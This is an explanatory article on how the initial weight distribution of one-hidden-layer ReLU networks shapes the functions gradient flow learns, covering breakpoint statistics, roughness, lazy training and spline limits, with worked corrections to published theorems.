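# Predicting a neural network's inductive bias from its initial weights

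## What does it mean to predict a network's inductive bias from its initial weights?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function reproduces a set of example inputs and outputs. Usually, many functions reproduce the examples equally well but differ on other inputs. The *inductive bias* of a training procedure is its tendency to end at some of these functions rather than others. For one simple class of networks, much of this tendency can be calculated before training from the random distribution of the starting numbers.

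Suppose a network is trained on three data points: y = 0 at x = −1, y = 1 at x = 0, and y = 0 at x = 1. Straight lines between neighbouring points form a tent that fits the data with zero error. The smooth arch 1 − 1.5x² + 0.5|x|³ also fits exactly, as does the tent plus 10 sin(πx), which drops to about −9.5 and climbs to about 10.5. At x = 0.5, the three curves have values of 0.5, about 0.69 and 10.5, so the data alone don't determine what a trained network will output there.

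Every learning procedure, however crude, has an inductive bias. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the two outermost lines forever. Almost every curve this procedure can return keeps rising or falling outside the data, so it will never match a daily rhythm over the long run, however many days are logged. The site discusses inductive bias because it determines what AI systems will do in situations unlike their training examples.

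The tent is the *linear spline* of the data, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The arch is the *natural cubic spline*, which has the smallest integrated squared second derivative, ∫ f″(x)² dx, of all curves through the data. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, so this is the curve that bends least, by a measure that counts sharp bends heavily because of the squaring. It consists of cubic pieces that join smoothly, and it continues as a straight line beyond the outermost points. For the three points above, its integral is 6. The parabola 1 − x² also fits them, but its integral is 8 between x = −1 and x = 1. The tent's integral is not finite, because its slope jumps at a single point.

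### The network and how it trains

The simplest network that can produce all this variety has one input, one output and a single layer of H *hidden units* in between. H is the *width*. Each unit applies the *ReLU* function (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: (z)₊ = max(0, z). The whole network is

f(x) = b₀ + Σ vᵢ (wᵢx + bᵢ)₊,

with the sum running over the H units. Unit i has an input weight wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an output weight vᵢ, and b₀ is an overall offset. (The biases in this formula have nothing to do with inductive bias. The shared word is an accident.)

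As *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (Steinwart, 2019) explains, the graph of a unit with a nonzero input weight has exactly one kink, at x = −b/w, and is flat on one side of it and sloped on the other. The sum of H units is a chain of straight segments that can bend in at most H places, called the network's *breakpoints*. The change of slope that a unit contributes at its breakpoint is its *delta-slope*. The tent, 1 − (x)₊ − (−x)₊, needs only two units. No finite network equals the curved arch exactly, because its graph is made of straight segments, but many units with small delta-slopes can come as close as one likes. Large delta-slopes of alternating sign give zigzags as wild as the oscillating curve.

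Training reduces a measure of error, here the *squared loss*, L = ½ Σ (f(xₙ) − yₙ)², summed over the data points. *Gradient descent* does this in repeated small steps. Each step replaces θ, the full list of weights and biases, with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth path that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), called *gradient flow*. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) uses gradient flow, as does nearly all the theory in this area, because differential equations are easier to solve than long chains of discrete steps. Real training takes finite steps, usually on random subsets of the data, so a theorem about gradient flow describes an idealised version of training.

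Gradient flow is also convenient because it has no randomness. For given data, the initial weights determine the training path and therefore the final function, apart from ambiguous cases at the ReLU's kink. The initial weights therefore always "predict" the trained network, but obtaining that prediction requires running the training. The useful kind of prediction uses only the distribution of the initial weights to derive properties of the final function that hold for nearly every draw, once the network is wide enough for random variation in individual weights to average out.

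The puzzle of the three curves is also most acute in wide networks. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, call a network *over-parametrised* when it has far more parameters than training examples. A network of the form above has 3H + 1 parameters, so at width 100 it has 301 parameters and, in the example, only three equations to satisfy. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, point out that a perfect fit guarantees little, because once there are at least as many hidden units as data points, infinitely many parameter settings reach zero loss, and some of them give outputs larger than 9,999 in absolute value on more than 99 per cent of the inputs between −1 and 1.

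Training does not usually end at settings like that. *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines* (Sahs, Pyle and colleagues, 2022) describes how adding parameters beyond the point of zero training error tends to improve a deep network's predictions on new data, where classical statistics would expect them to get worse. Networks behave as if someone had added a penalty on complicated functions. Much of the literature calls this inductive bias *implicit regularisation*, because no such penalty was added.

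Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2025), in *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning*, attribute a network's inductive bias to its architecture, initialisation and training algorithm together. A calculation from the initial weights therefore holds the architecture and training algorithm fixed. It assumes one layer of ReLU units trained by gradient flow, and is used to work out what difference the starting distribution of the weights makes.

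### Where the weights start

Initial weights have to be random because identical units never become different. The gradient for a unit depends on that unit's own three numbers and on the network's current errors, so two units that start alike receive the same adjustment at every step, as Steinwart notes. A hundred identical units would share one breakpoint and stay flat on one side of it, so they could not fit the three points of the tent. Starting every number at zero is worse because the gradients for w, b and v all vanish, and only the offset b₀ can change.

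The two standard rules for how large the random weights should be came from people trying to get deep networks to train at all. Each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by some factor, so over many layers the signal fades to nothing if the factor is below one and explodes if it is above one. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, analyzed this for units that are almost linear near zero. The weights need variance 1/n_in to keep the signal steady on the way forward and 1/n_out to keep the gradients steady on the way back, where n_in and n_out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. They compromised on 2/(n_in + n_out).

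A ReLU is not close to linear at zero, since it discards half of a symmetric signal. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) redoes the variance calculation for ReLUs. Each layer now multiplies the signal's variance by ½ · n_in · Var(w), so to keep the variance constant, the scheme draws weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n_in. The correction compounds with depth. He's and Glorot's schemes gave nearly the same accuracy at 14 layers, and networks trained under both at 22 layers. At 30 layers, the network with He's weights trained, but the one with Glorot's stalled completely.

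For the one-input network, He's scheme gives the input weights a standard deviation of √2 and the output weights √(2/H). Strictly, the input weights should have a standard deviation of 1, because no ReLU acts on the raw input, but He and colleagues kept the factor of √2 for simplicity. Glorot's scheme gives both sets √(2/(H + 1)). At width 100, He's input weights are therefore about ten times larger than Glorot's, while the output weights are almost equal. Both schemes were designed to keep signals at a sensible size, so any preference they create for smooth or jagged curves is a side effect.

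The original initialisation schemes and the theory treat biases differently. He and colleagues set every bias to zero, and so did Glorot and Bengio in their experiments. But a unit's breakpoint sits at −b/w, so zero biases put every breakpoint at the origin, and the starting function is two straight lines that meet at x = 0, whatever the width. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, observe that zero biases are common at initialisation but do not persist during training. Even so, a theory that predicts the final function from the starting breakpoints needs them spread along the axis from the outset. In the 2022 article by Sahs and colleagues, "He initialization" therefore means He's variances for the weights combined with random biases, which were not part of He's scheme.

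On this point, the theory's assumptions are closer to the default in PyTorch, a widely used software library, than to the 2015 recipe. Unless the user specifies otherwise, PyTorch's *linear.py* draws the weights and biases of a standard layer uniformly between −1/√n_in and 1/√n_in. In a network with one input, the hidden weights and biases are therefore both uniform between −1 and 1, which the theory covers.

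### Calculating, sampling and training

There are three ways to learn what a network is biased towards, and the first is to calculate it. We can use probability theory to derive the distribution of breakpoints and delta-slopes from the distributions of w, b and v, and so the typical shape of the untrained function. We can then use a theorem about gradient flow to work out which of the zero-loss functions training reaches from there. For the three-point example, a successful calculation predicts, before training, whether a wide network's output at x = 0.5 will be near 0.5 or near 0.69, and how that output changes with the initial distribution.

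Another way is to sample the initial weights many times and look at which functions the untrained networks compute. This needs no theorem and works for any architecture a computer can run. The 2020 preprint *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* includes an experiment of this kind, which measures where the breakpoints fall in freshly initialised networks of several depths. Sampling doesn't show what training does, so applying its findings to trained networks requires assuming that training preserves whatever was common at the start, which may not be true.

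A third method is to train networks and observe what they learn. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues did this for several classification tasks in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of the network's improvement early in training, and that the network learned more complex functions later. Experiments like this measure the inductive bias of trained networks directly, which neither of the other methods is guaranteed to do. But each result covers only one architecture and one dataset, and doesn't by itself explain why the pattern holds or when it would stop.

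The following sections focus on calculating the inductive bias, and use samples of untrained networks and experiments on trained ones to check the calculations. They cover only networks with one input and one hidden layer, because exact formulas require this restriction. It also lets anyone plot the whole function and check a formula against it.

### How the work developed

Justin Sahs, Ryan Pyle, Ankit Patel and colleagues, most of them at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University, first presented the approach in a 2020 submission to the International Conference on Learning Representations, titled *A functional characterization of randomly initialized gradient descent in deep ReLU networks*. Their August 2020 preprint focused on networks with one hidden layer and one input. A revised version, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in May 2022, extended a central theorem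 from networks that start out perfectly flat to those with other starting functions. Williams and colleagues at New York University had independently derived closely similar results in June 2019, with cubic splines under some initial conditions and linear splines under others. The 2022 article acknowledges that one of the theorems by Williams and colleagues is more general than its own. In November 2019, Heiss and colleagues reached the smooth spline by another route, for networks in which only the output layer trains. In March 2025, Sahs, Pyle, Fabio Anselmi and Patel published the extension to many inputs and to activation functions other than the ReLU.

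## What function does an untrained shallow network compute?

A hidden unit's three numbers, w, b and v, are a poor guide to what the unit does to the graph. A unit with w = 2, b = 2 and v = 0.5 computes exactly the same thing as one with w = 20, b = 20 and v = 0.05. The 2022 article by Sahs and colleagues therefore replaces them with three quantities that anyone can read off the graph:

- the breakpoint, β = −b/w
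- the delta-slope, μ = wv
- the *orientation*, s, which is the sign of w. A unit with s = +1 is active to the right of its breakpoint, and a unit with s = −1 is active to the left.

On its active side, the unit contributes v(wx + b) = μ(x − β), and on the other side it contributes nothing. The network's output is b₀ plus these contributions. Here is a network with three units and b₀ = 0:

| Unit | w | b | v | β | μ | Active side | Slope change, left to right |
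|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | right | +1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −3 | right | −3 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | left | +1 |

Left of x = −1, only unit C is active and the graph has slope −1. At x = −1, unit A switches on and cancels that slope, so the graph is flat at height 2 until x = 0.5, where unit B switches on and the slope drops to −3. At x = 1, unit C switches off, and the slope is −2 from there on.

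Unit C has a delta-slope of −1, but the slope rises by 1 at its breakpoint because the unit's downward-sloping contribution ends there. From left to right, the slope changes by sμ, which equals v|w|. The sign does not affect any result that depends on squared delta-slopes.

Chen, Gamst and Walker (2018), in *Knots in random neural networks*, use v|w| throughout and rewrite every left-facing unit as a right-facing one plus a straight line. For unit C, for example, (1 − x)₊ = (x − 1)₊ + 1 − x. Any network of this kind is therefore a straight line plus a series of bends, added one at a time from left to right.

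### Rescaling and the second derivative

Multiplying a unit's w and b by a positive number α and dividing its v by α leaves β, μ and s unchanged. The function does not change either, because the ReLU satisfies (αz)₊ = α(z)₊ for positive α. This *weight scale* α does not affect the untrained function, although it strongly affects how the network trains. Without it, each unit is described by two continuous numbers and a sign instead of three continuous numbers.

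In their 2020 preprint, Sahs and colleagues state that only reordering and rescaling the units change the weights without changing the function. The three-unit network is a counterexample. Turning unit A to face left and unit C to face right, while keeping their slope changes at +1 and raising b₀ to 2, leaves the graph the same. This works only because A and C have equal slope changes. Continuous random weights produce such a coincidence with probability zero, so the error does not affect what follows.

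The second derivative of a network is zero along every straight segment. At each breakpoint the slope jumps, and the derivative of a jump is a *Dirac delta*, an idealised spike with no width and a finite area. So

f″(x) = Σ sᵢμᵢ δ(x − βᵢ).

In the example, the spikes at −1, 0.5 and 1 have areas 1, −3 and 1. An untrained network is then a set of random spikes, integrated twice, plus a straight line. Parhi, Bohra and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for any number of inputs in *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes*. They show that their random networks are the solutions of a differential equation driven by random spikes. They assume breakpoints spread evenly along the axis, which the standard initialisations do not produce.

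### Where the breakpoints fall

Suppose b, w and v are independent. To find the joint density of β and μ, change variables from (b, w, v) to (β, μ, u), where u is just another name for w. Then b = −βu and v = μ/u. The volume factor for the change is |u| × 1/|u| = 1, and integrating over u gives

p(β, μ) = ∫ p_b(−βu) p_w(u) p_v(μ/u) du.

If all three are normal with mean zero and standard deviations σ_b, σ_w and σ_v, the integrand has the form exp(−Au² − B/u²), apart from a constant. Its integral over the whole line is √(π/A) exp(−2√(AB)), so

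p(β, μ) = exp(−|μ|R / (σ_bσ_wσ_v)) / (2πσ_vR), where R = √(σ_b² + σ_w²β²).

This is the Gaussian half of Theorem 1 in the 2022 article. Integrating over μ leaves the density of the breakpoints alone:

p(β) = σ_bσ_w / (π(σ_b² + σ_w²β²)).

The breakpoints follow a *Cauchy distribution* with scale σ_b/σ_w, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. Half the breakpoints fall within one scale of the origin. The distribution depends only on the ratio of σ_b to σ_w, not on the width or the output weights. Steinwart had derived the same density in 2019 and illustrated the effect of a small ratio using He initialization for the weights and biases of standard deviation 0.1, which give a scale of about 0.07. Ten such random networks of 128 units were almost straight over the right-hand part of the interval from 0 to 1.

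Uniform distributions give a different shape. Let b, w and v be uniform on ±a_b, ±a_w and ±a_v. The breakpoint density is then

p(β) = (min{a_b/|β|, a_w})² / (4a_ba_w).

It is flat at a_w/(4a_b) out to a distance of a_b/a_w, and beyond that it falls as 1/β².

If the weights and biases are both uniform on [−1, 1], the breakpoint density is 1/4 between −1 and 1, so half the breakpoints fall there. Outside that interval the density is 1/(4β²). For t ≥ 1, the probability that a breakpoint lies further than t from the origin is 1/(2t), so a quarter of the breakpoints lie beyond ±2 and one in twenty beyond ±10. A Cauchy distribution with scale 1 is similar, with half its probability within ±1, about 30 per cent beyond ±2 and about 6 per cent beyond ±10.

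This example is exactly PyTorch's default for the hidden layer. PyTorch sets these weights with a routine named after Kaiming He, but with a setting that makes their variance 1/(3n_in), a sixth of the 2/n_in in He's scheme. Sahs and colleagues describe the PyTorch default as He initialisation in their preprint's experimental notes, so some of their experiments may have started from smaller weights than their theorems assume.

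If a unit's breakpoint lies outside the data, its orientation determines whether it is active on all the data or off on all of it. For data spanning −1 to 1, half of the units in a default PyTorch layer bend within the data. Another quarter are active across all the data and contribute a straight line. The last quarter are off at every data point, so they contribute nothing and their gradient is zero. For data between 0 and 1, the formulas in Steinwart give a quarter that bend, three eighths that are straight and three eighths that are off. If the data range includes zero, strictly positive biases would prevent units from being off across all the data, since a unit with b > 0 is active at x = 0.

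### How sharply each unit bends the graph

Position and sharpness are linked. In the Gaussian case, the delta-slope of a unit with a known breakpoint β follows a *Laplace distribution*, which is two exponential curves back to back, with scale

σ_bσ_wσ_v / √(σ_b² + σ_w²β²).

The scale of μ = wv is σ_wσ_v for a breakpoint at the origin and shrinks to about σ_bσ_v/|β| for one far away. Breakpoints far from the origin are rare and usually occur because |w| is small. A small |w| also makes μ small, so most of these breakpoints bend the graph only slightly.

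An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives an independent check on this link. They drew 20,000 random networks of 1,000 units each, with w and b standard normal and v equal to ±1. They turned all the units to face right, dropped the straight-line part, and measured the variance of what remained at each x. The variance grew as x² to the right of 1 but shrank as 1/|x| to the left of −1, and they reported not knowing why.

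The joint distribution explains both. In their set-up the mean squared delta-slope at β is 2/(1 + β²), so the variance at x should be

(2H/π) ∫ (x − β)² / (1 + β²)² dβ, taken over β < x.

For large positive x this approaches Hx², and for large negative x it approaches 2H/(3π|x|). Near the origin, the logarithm of the variance should be about 6.21 + 1.27x, whereas Chen and colleagues fitted roughly 6.26 + 1.21x. The integral would be infinite if sharpness did not depend on position.

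With Gaussian initial weights, each delta-slope μ is the product of two independent normal variables. Averaged over all positions, its density is K₀(|μ|/(σ_wσ_v))/(πσ_wσ_v), where K₀ is a modified Bessel function, and its variance is σ_w²σ_v². This distribution is far more peaked and heavy-tailed than a normal one, so most units hardly bend the graph and a few bend it a lot.

With uniform weights, the delta-slope μ at a given β has a triangular distribution that reaches zero at ±a_v·min{a_b/|β|, a_w}. The statement of Theorem 1 gives the wrong limit in both the preprint by Sahs and colleagues and the article. It limits |μ| to the smallest of a_ba_v/|β|, a_w and a_v, but the last two should be replaced by their product, a_wa_v. With a_w = a_v = 0.5, the printed formula would give a negative density for some delta-slopes between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof in the preprint has the correct limit.

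### Roughness

Sahs and colleagues measure how bent the whole initial function is by its *roughness*, the sum of the squared delta-slopes, Σμᵢ². They introduce it as the integral of the squared second derivative, ∫ f″(x)² dx, which the natural cubic spline minimises. For a finite network that integral is infinite, as it was for the tent. If we smooth a kink of size μ into a bend of width ε, the second derivative is μ/ε along the bend and its square integrates to μ²/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. The square of a Dirac delta is undefined, so the sum of squares has to be a separate definition.

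Roughness also depends on how many units share a kink. The tent has one kink, where the slope drops by 2. Its roughness is 2 if two units each contribute 1 to that drop, but 0.04 if a hundred units each contribute 0.02, even though the tent is the same.

Similarly, when a wide network follows a smooth curve f, each unit's delta-slope has magnitude about |f″(β)|/(H p(β)), and the roughness comes to (1/H) ∫ f″(x)²/p(x) dx. The roughness is therefore proportional to an integral of the squared second derivative that gives more weight to bending where breakpoints are scarce. Doubling the width halves the roughness of an unchanged curve.

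At initialisation, each unit's μ² has mean σ_w²σ_v², so the mean roughness of a network with H units is Hσ_w²σ_v². Under He's scheme, with σ_w² = 2 and σ_v² = 2/H, the mean is 4 at every width. Under Glorot's, both variances are 2/(H + 1), so the mean is 4H/(H + 1)², which is about 0.039 at width 100 and 0.004 at width 1,000.

PyTorch's default gives 1/9 at every width, because its output weights are uniform on ±1/√H and the variance of a delta-slope is a_w²a_v²/9. (The preprint's appendix prints this variance as 2a_w³a_v³/9. That cannot be right, since doubling a_v doubles every delta-slope and must quadruple the variance.)

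Theorem 2 of the article bounds how far a single draw can stray above the mean. For a normal variable, the mean fourth power is three times the squared variance, so the mean of μ⁴ is 9σ_w⁴σ_v⁴. Subtracting the square of the mean of μ² leaves a variance of 8σ_w⁴σ_v⁴ for each μ², and the roughness has variance 8Hσ_w⁴σ_v⁴. That is 128/H for He and 128H/(H + 1)⁴ for Glorot. *Cantelli's inequality* holds for any random quantity with a finite variance V: the chance of exceeding the mean by λ or more is at most V/(V + λ²). For He this gives

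P(roughness ≥ 4 + λ) ≤ 1 / (1 + λ²H/128).

For a He network of width H = 1,000, the chance of a roughness of 5 or more is at most 11 per cent, and the chance of 6 or more is at most 3 per cent. The real chance of 5 or more is well below 1 per cent, because 5 is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and the roughness is a sum of 1,000 independent terms. Under Glorot's scheme at the same width, the chance of a roughness above 0.005 is at most about 11 per cent. The bound is of little use for small networks. At width 10, it shows only that a He network has at most a 44 per cent chance of having at least twice the mean roughness.

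### Do initial functions get flatter with width?

Sahs and colleagues list as a main contribution the finding that common initialisations produce flat functions, which become flatter as the width grows. Their Theorem 2 only partly supports this, as they note when they describe the mean roughness under He initialisation as constant across widths. Roughness is also an awkward measure for comparing networks of different widths, because it falls with width even when the curve is unchanged.

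The slope of the function at a fixed input is a more direct test. It is the sum of the delta-slopes of the units active there. Reversing the signs of both w and b in a unit gives equally likely values under any symmetric initialisation. The reversal switches the unit between active and inactive at that input but does not change μ². Each unit therefore contributes half of its μ² to the variance on average, so the variance of the slope at any input is exactly half the mean roughness. The table compares widths 100 and 10,000.

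| Scheme | Standard deviation of one delta-slope | Mean roughness | Standard deviation of the slope at any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.2 → 0.02 | 4 → 4 | 1.41 → 1.41 |
| Glorot | 0.020 → 0.0002 | 0.039 → 0.0004 | 0.14 → 0.014 |
| PyTorch default | 0.033 → 0.0033 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.24 → 0.24 |

As the network widens, each unit's bend shrinks under all three schemes, but the function as a whole flattens only under Glorot's. A He network of any width starts with a typical slope of about 1.4, which is steeper than the sides of the tent. A PyTorch network can reasonably be called flat, but widening it does not make it flatter.

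Widening the network does make its graph look smoother. Chen and colleagues compare the slope of a random network to a random walk that takes one step at each breakpoint as x increases, so the function is an integrated random walk. They treat the steps as identically distributed, which is not quite right, because steps far from the origin are smaller. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the slope approaches Brownian motion, which is continuous but jagged at every scale. The limiting function therefore has no kinks, but it still has no finite second derivative. Chen and colleagues' plots of networks with 1,000 units look smooth even though nearly every pixel contains a breakpoint.

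Parhi and colleagues prove a limit theorem that supports the same point for evenly spread breakpoints. If the output weights are normal with variance inversely proportional to the density of breakpoints, the random function converges, as that density grows, to a *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. That process is not flat, because the number of bends grows as fast as their variance shrinks. The variance in He initialization, 2/H, shrinks at this rate. Certain heavy-tailed output weights instead lead to a non-Gaussian limit.

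Glorot's scheme flattens the function because it shrinks the input weights too. If the biases keep a standard deviation of 1, this also spreads out the breakpoints. At width 1,000, their Cauchy scale is about 22, and only about 28 of the 1,000 breakpoints fall between −1 and 1. The roughness formula doesn't account for this spread because it adds up bends along the entire axis, regardless of where the data are.

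Initial functions are also simple in a way that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Chen and colleagues counted how often random networks with 10,000 units cross zero. A graph with 10,000 breakpoints could cross zero up to 10,001 times. For each of 18 combinations of normal, uniform and two-valued distributions, the average number of crossings over 20,000 networks was between 0.99 and 1.01. They conjecture that the expected number approaches one as the number of units grows, but did not find a proof.

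### Two predictions about training

The first prediction, from Sahs and colleagues, is that curvature far from the origin will be hard to fit, because a network needs breakpoints wherever its target curves and standard initialisations put few of them far out. In a PyTorch network of width 100, on average about 50 breakpoints start between −1 and 1, but only 0.5 start between 9 and 11. The origin is the zero of the input's units, so if the inputs were temperatures between 15 and 25 degrees, the same network would start with fewer than one breakpoint, on average, in the range of the data.

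The prediction assumes that training does not move the breakpoints far. If all biases are initialized to zero, every breakpoint starts at zero and training has to move them. In the example studied in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020), the breakpoints moved very fast at first and then slowed down. One can also avoid this problem by drawing each breakpoint β uniformly over the range of the data and setting b = −wβ.

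The second prediction is that a network whose initial function is rough will still compute a rough function after training. Suppose two neighbouring data points lie at x = 0 and x = 1, and the initial function has a spike between them, with slope changes of 8, −16 and 8 at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The spike is 2 units high and adds 384 to the roughness. It adds nothing at either data point, so it causes no training error and produces no gradient that would remove it. Sahs and colleagues give a shorter argument that the initial function's influence remains, because each delta-slope at time t equals its initial value plus whatever training has added. That alone proves little, because the same is true of any quantity that changes over time, including those whose final value doesn't depend on their initial value. The prediction needs a theorem about which zero-loss function gradient flow reaches,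 which is easiest to prove when the breakpoints stay at their initial positions.

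## Which function does training choose when the breakpoints stay fixed?

If every breakpoint stays at its initial position, only the delta-slopes can change. Training then becomes a linear regression, and its endpoint can be calculated exactly. Whether the breakpoints stay fixed depends on how fast they move compared with how fast the delta-slopes change.

### How fast breakpoints and delta-slopes move

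Let rₙ = yₙ − f(xₙ) be the *residual* at data point n, the amount by which the network's output there still has to rise. For one hidden unit, let R be the sum of the residuals over the data points where the unit is active, and let Q be the sum of rₙxₙ over the same points. Gradient flow on the squared loss changes the unit's three numbers at the rates

dw/dt = vQ, db/dt = vR, dv/dt = wQ + bR.

Differentiating β = −b/w and μ = wv and substituting these rates gives

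dβ/dt = −(v/w)(R + βQ)

dμ/dt = (w² + v²)Q − w²βR.

Theorem 6 in the 2022 article by Sahs and colleagues has the same two equations with every sign on the right-hand side reversed. The article defines the residual as target minus prediction, but its printed signs are correct only for prediction minus target. The proof in their preprint switches to prediction minus target with no note of the change. A right-facing unit with β = 0 and positive w and v can be used to check the signs. If the targets lie above the predictions wherever the unit is active, R is positive, so the breakpoint moves left, which raises the unit's output and reduces the error. With the printed signs, the breakpoint would move right and increase the error.

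The weight scale α multiplies w and b and divides v, so it turns v/w into v/(α²w), and the breakpoint's speed scales as 1/α². In the second equation, w² grows as α² while v² shrinks as 1/α², so for large α the delta-slope's speed scales roughly as α². For example, rescaling the unit with w = 2, b = 2 and v = 0.5 by α = 10 lowers v/w from 0.25 to 0.0025 and raises w² + v² from 4.25 to about 400. The rescaled unit's breakpoint moves 100 times more slowly, and its delta-slope changes about 100 times faster.

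The α² rule fails for small α, where the v² term takes over and the delta-slope speeds up again. According to the equations, the speeds of the breakpoint and the delta-slope both grow as 1/α² in that limit, and their ratio settles at a value proportional to 1/μ. Sahs and colleagues describe small α as a regime in which breakpoints move a lot and delta-slopes very little, but breakpoints travel far there because the delta-slopes are small, although the delta-slopes also change quickly.

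### Two ways to hold the breakpoints still

Lemma 2 of the article covers the opposite limit. The network starts at (αw₀, αb₀, 0), with every output weight at zero, and α goes to infinity. In this limit, the breakpoints and orientations do not change during training.

A rough estimate explains why. To fit the data, the delta-slopes must reach a size that does not depend on α. Since μ = wv and w is of order α, v only has to grow to about 1/α, so v/w, which sets a breakpoint's speed, never gets much above 1/α². The delta-slopes move at a speed of order α², so training is essentially over after a time of order 1/α². Multiplying the breakpoint's speed by this time gives a drift of about 1/α⁴, so increasing α tenfold reduces the drift by a factor of about 10,000. The preprint's proof instead applies a general theorem on "lazy training", which bounds the difference between the network and its linear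 approximation by a constant divided by α.

Williams and colleagues found a way to predict from a unit's initial weights whether its breakpoint will adapt to the data. Under gradient flow, v² − w² − b² stays constant because the contributions from the three rates above cancel. The breakpoint barely moves if this number is strongly negative and adapts to the data if it is strongly positive. For the two equivalent units above, the values are −7.75 and about −800.

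A large width has the same effect as a large α. Under He's scheme and PyTorch's default, the output weights shrink as 1/√H while the input weights keep their size, so v/w shrinks too. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, prove that for such networks, training every weight and training only the output weights produce functions that differ by order 1/√H, with high probability over the initial draw. Glorot's scheme gives v and w the same spread at every width, so it does not meet the theorem's conditions, and widening the network does not keep its breakpoints fixed.

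The function that training chooses also depends on how the network is parametrised. In some theoretical work, the initial output weights are drawn with constant size and the whole sum is divided by √H instead. This is the *neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrisation*. Each breakpoint still moves very little, but together the H shifts have an effect on the function that does not vanish. Williams and colleagues show that they add a component for which training penalises slope instead of curvature, so the final function can have kinks at the data points even in the infinite-width limit. The results below are for the ordinary parametrisation.

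### Training ends at the nearest solution

Once the breakpoints are fixed, the output at a data point is a weighted sum,

f(xₙ) = Σ μᵢφᵢ(xₙ),

where φᵢ(x) is x − βᵢ on the active side of unit i and zero on the other side. (The article drops the offset b₀ here.) Let Φ be the table of these numbers, with one row for each of the N data points and one column for each unit. Gradient flow on the delta-slopes is then dμ/dt = Φᵀr, which means that every change to μ is a combination of the rows of Φ.

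Theorem 7 of the article follows almost at once. Suppose training starts at μ₀ and ends at a perfect fit μ\*, and let μ′ be any other perfect fit. Both give the same outputs on the data, so Φ(μ′ − μ\*) = 0, which makes μ′ − μ\* perpendicular to every row of Φ. But μ\* − μ₀ is a combination of those rows. The two differences are therefore at right angles, and by Pythagoras

‖μ′ − μ₀‖² = ‖μ′ − μ\*‖² + ‖μ\* − μ₀‖².

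So μ\* is closer to the starting point than any other perfect fit.

The smallest example has two right-facing units, with breakpoints at 0 and 1, and one data point, y = 5 at x = 2. Any delta-slopes with 2μ₁ + μ₂ = 5 fit it. From a flat start, training ends at μ₁ = 2 and μ₂ = 1. The first unit's delta-slope is twice the second's because the first unit has twice the influence on the data point. If training starts with μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 3 instead, it ends at μ₁ = 0.8 and μ₂ = 3.4. Both networks fit the point, but their roughness is 5 in the first case and 12.2 in the second.

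Theorem 7 also shows that a rough start can lead to a rough finish. The initial μ₀ is the sum of a combination of the rows of Φ and a part perpendicular to all of them. Training replaces the first part with the combination that fits the data and leaves the second unchanged. The spike with slope changes of 8, −16 and 8 between two data points lies entirely in the second part, so training doesn't shrink it. In general, the final roughness equals the roughness reached from a flat start plus the roughness of the unchanged part.

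In a wide network, training leaves nearly all of the initial roughness in place. The rows of Φ span at most N of the H directions. Under He's scheme, a delta-slope at a given breakpoint has a variance of at most 8/H, so the part that training can replace has an average roughness of at most 8N/H. With 20 data points and 1,000 units, that is at most 0.16, out of a mean initial roughness of 4. The 2022 article's extension of the theorem beyond flat starts therefore matters for He networks.

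### When a perfect fit exists

Theorem 7 assumes that the training error reaches zero, so the network needs enough breakpoints in the right places. Sahs and colleagues call the arrangement *lonely* if no two data points lie between the same two neighbouring breakpoints. A lonely arrangement makes a perfect fit possible. The graph starts as a straight line through the leftmost data point. Its slope can change at each breakpoint, and one change before each new data point is enough to hit it. The network must be able to produce the first straight line. It can do so if, for example, some units are active on all the data, which is nearly certain in a wide network.

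There are (H + 1)!/(N!(H + 1 − N)!) ways to place the N data points, in order, into different gaps. For the three tent points and 100 units, this gives 166,650 lonely arrangements, each with infinitely many perfect fits. The article uses this count as a lower bound on the number of global minima.

For evenly spaced breakpoints and uniformly scattered data points, the article gives the probability that the initial arrangement is lonely as 1 − exp(−N²/(H + 1)), where N is the number of data points and H is the network's width. That can't be right, because the formula falls towards zero as the network widens, whereas the probability should rise. For 20 data points, it gives 33 per cent at width 1,000 and 10 per cent at width 4,000.

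The correct calculation is the birthday problem, with gaps in place of days and data points in place of people. The first point can land anywhere, the second has to avoid one gap out of H + 1, the third has to avoid two, and so on. Multiplying the chances gives

P(lonely) = Π (1 − k/(H + 1)) ≈ exp(−N(N − 1)/(2(H + 1))),

with k running from 1 to N − 1. For 20 data points, this is about 62 per cent at width 400, 83 per cent at width 1,000 and 95 per cent at width 4,000. The article's conclusion survives the correction, because a width proportional to N² still makes a lonely arrangement likely.

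In practice, initial breakpoints are random, which makes the result somewhat worse. If they come from the same distribution as the data, the exponent roughly doubles, and the 83 per cent at width 1,000 drops to about 68 per cent.

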